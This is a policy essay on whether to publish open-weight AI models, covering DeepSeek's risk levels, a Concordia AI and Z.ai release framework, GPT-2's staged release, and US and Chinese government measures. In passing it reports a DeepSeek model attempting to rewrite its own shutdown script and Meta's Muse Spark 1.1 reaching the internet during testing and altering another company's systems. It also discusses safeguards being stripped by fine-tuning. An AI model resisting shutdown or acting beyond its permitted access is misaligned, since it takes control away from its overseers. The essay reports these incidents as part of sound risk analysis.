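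For difficult work, a two-year-old open model couldn't put the same pressure on Anthropic's prices as a new one. GLM-5.2 came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Customers also seem to want new models. GLM-5.2's daily traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, grew 27-fold in its first week there.

### Control and privacy

The suspension of Fable 5 showed customers that they can lose access to a model someone else controls. The US controls, which also covered Mythos, seriously disrupted foreign companies and governments, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. American companies' use of Chinese models surged while Fable 5 was unavailable. Neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers.

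If a company loses access to Fable 5 for 18 days, it can keep its customer service running on an older, weaker model, but its hardest engineering problems may have to wait unless an open model is nearly as capable.

OpenRouter's traffic figures are weak evidence about control or privacy, because its users send their text to companies that host the models. If one host closes, users can switch to another that offers the same open model, but they need their own copy and the hardware to run it if they want to keep their data to themselves.

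Privacy depends on where a model runs, so a small model protects confidential records as well as a large one. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' letters can probably use a model that fits on an office computer. Hugging Face had a harder task and may have needed a better model. Commey's calculation counts privacy and local control as benefits of release, but it uses illustrative values for them, not measured ones. The savings on OpenRouter can't provide those measurements, because a business may value confidentiality far more than a lower bill, or hardly at all.

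### Safety research

The experiments on released weights give some idea of what safety researchers need. The researchers who measured the safety gap, those who taught Qwen2.5 to reason at length and those who filtered training data all had to change the weights, which customers of a hosted model can't freely do. None of them needed the most capable open model available at the time.

Larger models still matter for some questions. Dombrowski and colleagues could see how far the safety gap widened only because Meta had published a very large Llama. If developers stopped publishing stronger models, researchers could continue most of this work for some time, but they would gradually become less sure that their results applied to the best systems. Providers could reduce that uncertainty by letting trusted outsiders retrain and examine hosted models.

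Withholding the weights of new models would make some research on them unnecessary. Government testers had to examine GLM-5.2's safeguards because anyone could download it. If Z.ai had withheld the weights, outsiders could have learned less about the model, but they would also have had less reason to worry about what people with copies might do.

### Misuse that nobody sees

In December 2025, Transformer could point to few cases in which DeepSeek's models had caused serious harm. That reassurance was out of date less than a year later, when CrowdStrike published its findings on Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike also counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of that rise may come from better detection, and the count isn't limited to open-weight models.

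Much of what investigators know comes from attackers' carelessness. CrowdStrike studied four other groups that had used Claude and DeepSeek between May and August 2026, and all four had left their AI systems open to anyone on the internet, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. Including Vapor Panda and Unit 42's hacker, outsiders could study six operations because of such mistakes. If, as an illustration, only one operation in ten were this careless, there would be about 60 in all.

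Even when a victim detects an attack, it may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it had a detailed log but still didn't know whether the model was hosted or open-weight. OpenAI could examine its own records and publish a technical report. If the attacker had been running a downloaded model on their own hardware, no company would have had such records.

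Attackers also take time to adopt new models. The four groups almost always used older versions, partly to save money. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents with Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. The harm seen so far therefore comes mostly from models weaker than the best ones already public, and attackers may not be using a new model only because it is still too expensive.

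When disasters are rare, a few years without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. If disasters happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rate × T). This chance falls to 5% when the rate is about 3/T, so T years without a disaster rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about three months by early December 2026, and three months without a disaster rules out only rates above about 12 a year.

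Greenblatt's estimate for models that help amateurs make biological weapons was far lower. If such models raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.33 percentage points and had been public for four years, there would be almost a 99% chance that they had caused no pandemics. People who think Greenblatt is far too pessimistic would also expect them to have caused none.

The record is more useful for judging predictions of frequent harm than predictions of rare harm. It counts against the prediction that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, would cause a disaster soon afterwards. It is also more informative about hacking than about biological attacks, because hacking is much more common.

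Many benefits are hidden for the same reason as the misuse. Coinbase has good reason to announce that it cut its bills, and Hugging Face chose to describe its investigation in public. But a clinic that runs a small model on its own computer to keep patients' letters private doesn't appear in OpenRouter's traffic and has no particular reason to tell anyone.

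## Where developers and governments have drawn the line

Developers have had to decide which weights to publish without good figures on either misuse or benefits. The first prominent case of a developer withholding weights was in 2019, with a model that now looks very weak.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights. It could only continue whatever text a user gave it, and it never refused. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse, so it published a much smaller version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

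OpenAI used the time to study GPT-2 with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. Another team showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. But it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two researchers at Brown University had also published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

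People who favour caution cite GPT-2 because OpenAI waited less than nine months, learned something and then published everything. Their opponents cite it because a flood of machine-written fake news didn't follow, and because someone else released a copy before OpenAI had finished waiting. Both accounts are accurate. GPT-2 is decent evidence that a short delay by one developer does little harm while others keep publishing, but it is poor evidence about dangerous models because it was nowhere near dangerous itself.

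### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers computer attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. In each area, DeepSeek places a new model at one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the conditions for publishing weights at each level.

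| Level | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, steps to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

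A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after protective measures, according to Exame. Because DeepSeek judges each area separately, a model with mediocre general scores could still be rated L3 in biology.

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters used on its own service, since those filters don't come with the download. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

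If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek will state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. It plans to review its AI risk policy at least once a year, as Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports. So far it hasn't said that any particular model will stay closed.

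DeepSeek judges its own compliance. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams that include safety, legal affairs, models and products, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 (2026), who reports these details in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek requires the people who test models to be independent of those who release them. But its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, with no fixed numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the margin for an L3 model, so outsiders may learn that a margin exists but not how wide it is.

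Even so, few Chinese developers had done as much. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. The companies had published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

### A limit that depends on rivals

The L3 rule is close to the one that the argument for stopping early supports. DeepSeek has to show that a model is safe by some margin before publishing it, and a lack of proof that the model is dangerous isn't enough. The weakness is in how models are classified as L3. On the invented scale used earlier, where 100 is the dangerous level and the safety-margin calculation put the stopping point at 81.8, a model that scores 85 could fall into any of the three levels.

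| Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level of a model that scores 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 83 | L3 |
| 80 | 95 | L2 |
| 90 | 105 | L1 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row and too capable to publish by the earlier calculation. DeepSeek's scrutiny falls only because other developers have moved ahead.

Under DeepSeek's rule, a developer that always trails the closed frontier would never have a model rated L3, however dangerous its models became. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the closed frontier at computer attacks, so it would have been L2 in that area. Its developer would have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval, but not a documented margin. The choice of tests also matters, because GLM-5.3 would have been L3 on the flaw-finding test where it beat two leading American models. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, a new model that is slightly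 worse at hacking is only L1.

There is a reasonable case for comparing models this way, since nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is but anyone can run two models on the same test. A new model also adds little risk if attackers already have one just as good. But the comparison leaves out the cost of running a model. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips. A slightly weaker model that ran on a gaming computer would reach far more people and still count as L1.

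The rule can also become stricter if closed developers slow down while DeepSeek keeps improving, because DeepSeek's models will then reach L3 sooner. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards.

A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level in biology, avoids this drift because it doesn't change when a competitor publishes something new. But the developer has to determine whether its model has reached that threshold, which is harder than comparing two scores. DeepSeek's red lines could also prevent drift if a model had to stay a documented distance below them at every level, but the policy currently requires this only from L3.

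DeepSeek's tests may also miss some of the danger. Testing a model with service filters switched off shows how it behaves as downloaded, but not what a hostile owner could train it to do, which OpenAI tried to find out with gpt-oss. DeepSeek also separates a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so. This distinction is useful for assessing loss of control but not misuse, because a fully obedient model might have no tendency to deceive until its owner told it to.

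### A lower threshold for open weights

In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It treats an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a hosted model.

Under this reasoning, a model crosses the threshold when exposure to harm exceeds what society can absorb. Exposure depends on where people run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do. Better defences, such as DNA manufacturers screening their orders, increase how much harm society can absorb and so raise the threshold. Publishing the weights increases exposure because people can run the model anywhere and the developer can't exclude anyone.

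When measuring capability, the developer can test a hosted model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but it should run a worst-case fine-tuning test on an open-weight model.

The earlier example of a million owners illustrates how much lower the threshold for open weights might be. In that example, an average of one owner a year attempted mass harm, and the attempt succeeded with probability s. If a host blocked nine in ten such attempts, a hosted model with s = 0.1 would carry a yearly risk of about 1%. To be as safe, an open-weight model would have to be a tenth as useful to attackers, with s = 0.01. If the host could block only half of the attempts, the open-weight model would have to be half as useful.

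The framework gives no such figure and asks developers for an overall judgement. It sorts models into three zones:

- Green. The developer can publish, because the risk is acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously retrained versions.
- Yellow. The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model while it studies whether to publish.
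- Red. The developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong here after publication, the developer can only help others respond.

The green zone is a stricter test than DeepSeek's L1, since a model doesn't qualify merely by being weaker than something already public. But the framework does recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed models. It also tells developers to review their thresholds periodically, in case small increases in risk have added up.

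DeepSeek agrees with the framework that a developer can do more than either publish a model or keep it closed. In February, Özcan and colleagues had argued for tiered release. The framework's example is GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate it, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety checks.

This was a defender-first window, but probably a short one. Z.ai issued its release statement on 14 August and published the weights at the end of the month. If the partners' access began with the statement, they had about two weeks, though they may well have started earlier. In Commey's starting case, a two-week window gives defenders about a 9% chance of deploying protection before attackers catch up or the weights come out, compared with 42% for a three-month window. The framework doesn't include the test results that led Z.ai to publish, so outsiders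 can't tell which zone the model belonged in.

### Weaker hackers and a closed flagship

Other Chinese companies also became more careful in 2026. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba still releases weights for some models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared alongside news that Alibaba had opened a smaller one, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Publishing small models and hosting the strongest one is roughly what the argument for stopping early recommends, but it is also a good way to sell access, and it isn't clear from Alibaba's decision which reason mattered more.

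Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models would become capable enough at computer attacks, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from training a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but not a complete solution.

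This approach leaves the model obedient and gives its owner less to misuse. A helpful side effect under DeepSeek's policy is that a new open-weight model no better at hacking than existing ones doesn't raise the standard for L1, however good it is at everything else.

Because hacking draws on general programming skill, an owner may be able to undo the reduction. Moonshot could run a worst-case fine-tuning test to estimate how hard that would be. In the meantime, attackers can keep using the original Kimi K3.

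### What governments have done

China's government has encouraged open models while preparing to limit the strongest. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize the chance to promote open source, according to The Wire China. In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the deployment abroad of language models that officials deem "world-leading".

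People in any country can download published weights, so an export ban would presumably stop developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered. It would apply to all Chinese developers, so none would lose customers to a less careful domestic rival. But the ban on attack tools applies to abilities that are already dangerous, which leaves no safety margin. The "world-leading" clause could apply earlier, but, like DeepSeek's levels, it depends on what competitors can do.

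Preventing mass harm may not be the main purpose, either. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. A government with that view would want to keep the ability for itself, and might not object much to a dangerous model that was no use against China.

The US government reviews powerful models before release under a nominally voluntary programme. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently exempts open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposals to restrict Chinese open models, and thinks they won a broader concession than they needed.

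During security testing, Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the review covers only closed models, the exemption would have the odd effect of letting Meta avoid review by choosing a release it can't reverse.

Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed and base their decision on what it can do. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the common objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a hosted model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or by training another model on its answers, but a host can still ban users and withdraw the model.

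The government would then need a way to stop a model that failed. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while attackers abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get models through Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, all of which are subject to US law. This answer is more convincing for a model that needs 64 chips than for one that fits on a home computer. For anything beyond US jurisdiction, MacCarthy suggests cooperating with China and requiring any model sold in the US to comply with safety rules.

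### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

By July 2026, American companies were worried that the government would ban them from using Chinese open models. Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions on 24 July, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

The letter's case is mainly economic. Companies can use a cheap open model for routine work and pay for a leading model only when they need one. They can adapt an open model with their own data and keep what they build without depending on a single supplier. The letter also argues that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

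The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against imposing restrictions prematurely. If they mean harm that a model has already caused, their position is the opposite of stopping early, because by then people have copies. If a dangerous result in a laboratory test is enough, their position is much closer to stopping early. They support rigorous testing but don't specify what kind of evidence would justify holding a model back.

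Many signatories profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run their own models, Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Coinbase has cut its AI costs by using Chinese models. But CrowdStrike also signed. It studies cyberattacks and evidently thought open weights were worth supporting, though it also sells protection against those attacks. Three months after signing, it exposed a spying campaign that ran mostly on DeepSeek.

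Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for safety, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and its most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret.

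Amodei wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against companies that train models on large quantities of answers from a competitor's models. He also wants to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

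Anthropic has commercial interests too. It sells hosted models and competes with cheap Chinese ones. Its measures on chips and copying would slow those competitors whether or not their models were dangerous. Testing requirements would apply to Anthropic as well, but an open-weight model would have more difficulty passing if testers used it the way a hostile owner might. The greater risk may justify this, but it would still help companies that sell hosted access. However, Amodei explicitly rejects a ban that he says would protect American AI companies from competition.

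Amodei's proposal doesn't specify what test result should prevent a release, who should decide or how wide the safety margin should be. A law that followed it could require every developer to run a worst-case fine-tuning test and still let them all publish whatever the results. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer. Developers using this method try to confine selected abilities to parts of a model that they can leave out of the release. Tse and colleagues note that it has worked only at small scale so far.

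### Who decides, and what a defector can do

These rules and proposals differ in when they would stop a release, who decides, and how well they would still work if one developer published a dangerous model anyway.

| Rule or proposal | When it stops a release | Who decides | If one developer publishes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | Before any evidence of harm | OpenAI | The delay loses much of its purpose |
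| DeepSeek's policy | Before the dangerous level at L3; less certain at L1 and L2 | DeepSeek's committee | DeepSeek's own requirements become looser |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | Before the dangerous level, by an unstated distance | Each developer | The threshold stays, but the added risk of each later release looks smaller |
| Reduced hacking ability | Never; it makes the released model weaker | Each developer | Attackers use the other model |
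| China's draft export controls | When a model can attack critical targets or leads the world | The Chinese government | It can punish a Chinese developer but not a foreign one |
| US review | Apparently never, for open weights | The US government | No effect |
| The open letter | After "demonstrated harms" | Policymakers | Policymakers react after people have copies |
| Anthropic's proposal | Before release, at a level nobody has set | Not specified | Testing fails unless other countries require it too |

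All of these rules are based mainly on capability. None forbids publishing a model because it is fully obedient. This makes sense when people who download a model can remove its refusals, because a developer could satisfy a rule against obedient models by adding safeguards that users would remove within a day. If someone found safeguards that survived retraining, a rule about obedience could let developers publish more capable models than a rule about capability alone.

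DeepSeek's policy has an unusual problem with defectors. An L1 release can't raise the open-weight record, so if every developer followed the policy, only releases that a committee had reviewed would raise the record in each area. But one developer that didn't follow it could raise the record for all of them. DeepSeek could prevent this by keeping its reference models fixed for a year, or by refusing to count a rival's release that hadn't passed a similar review. DeepSeek would then sometimes withhold a model no better than one already public, and its customers would probably go to the rival.

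A national law would protect a careful developer from careless competitors at home, but not from those abroad. Amodei and MacCarthy therefore both want China and the United States to cooperate. Amodei thinks an agreement might begin with biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China as much as anyone. The two governments share less interest in limiting hacking, because each may want to keep its own best tools while restricting the other's.
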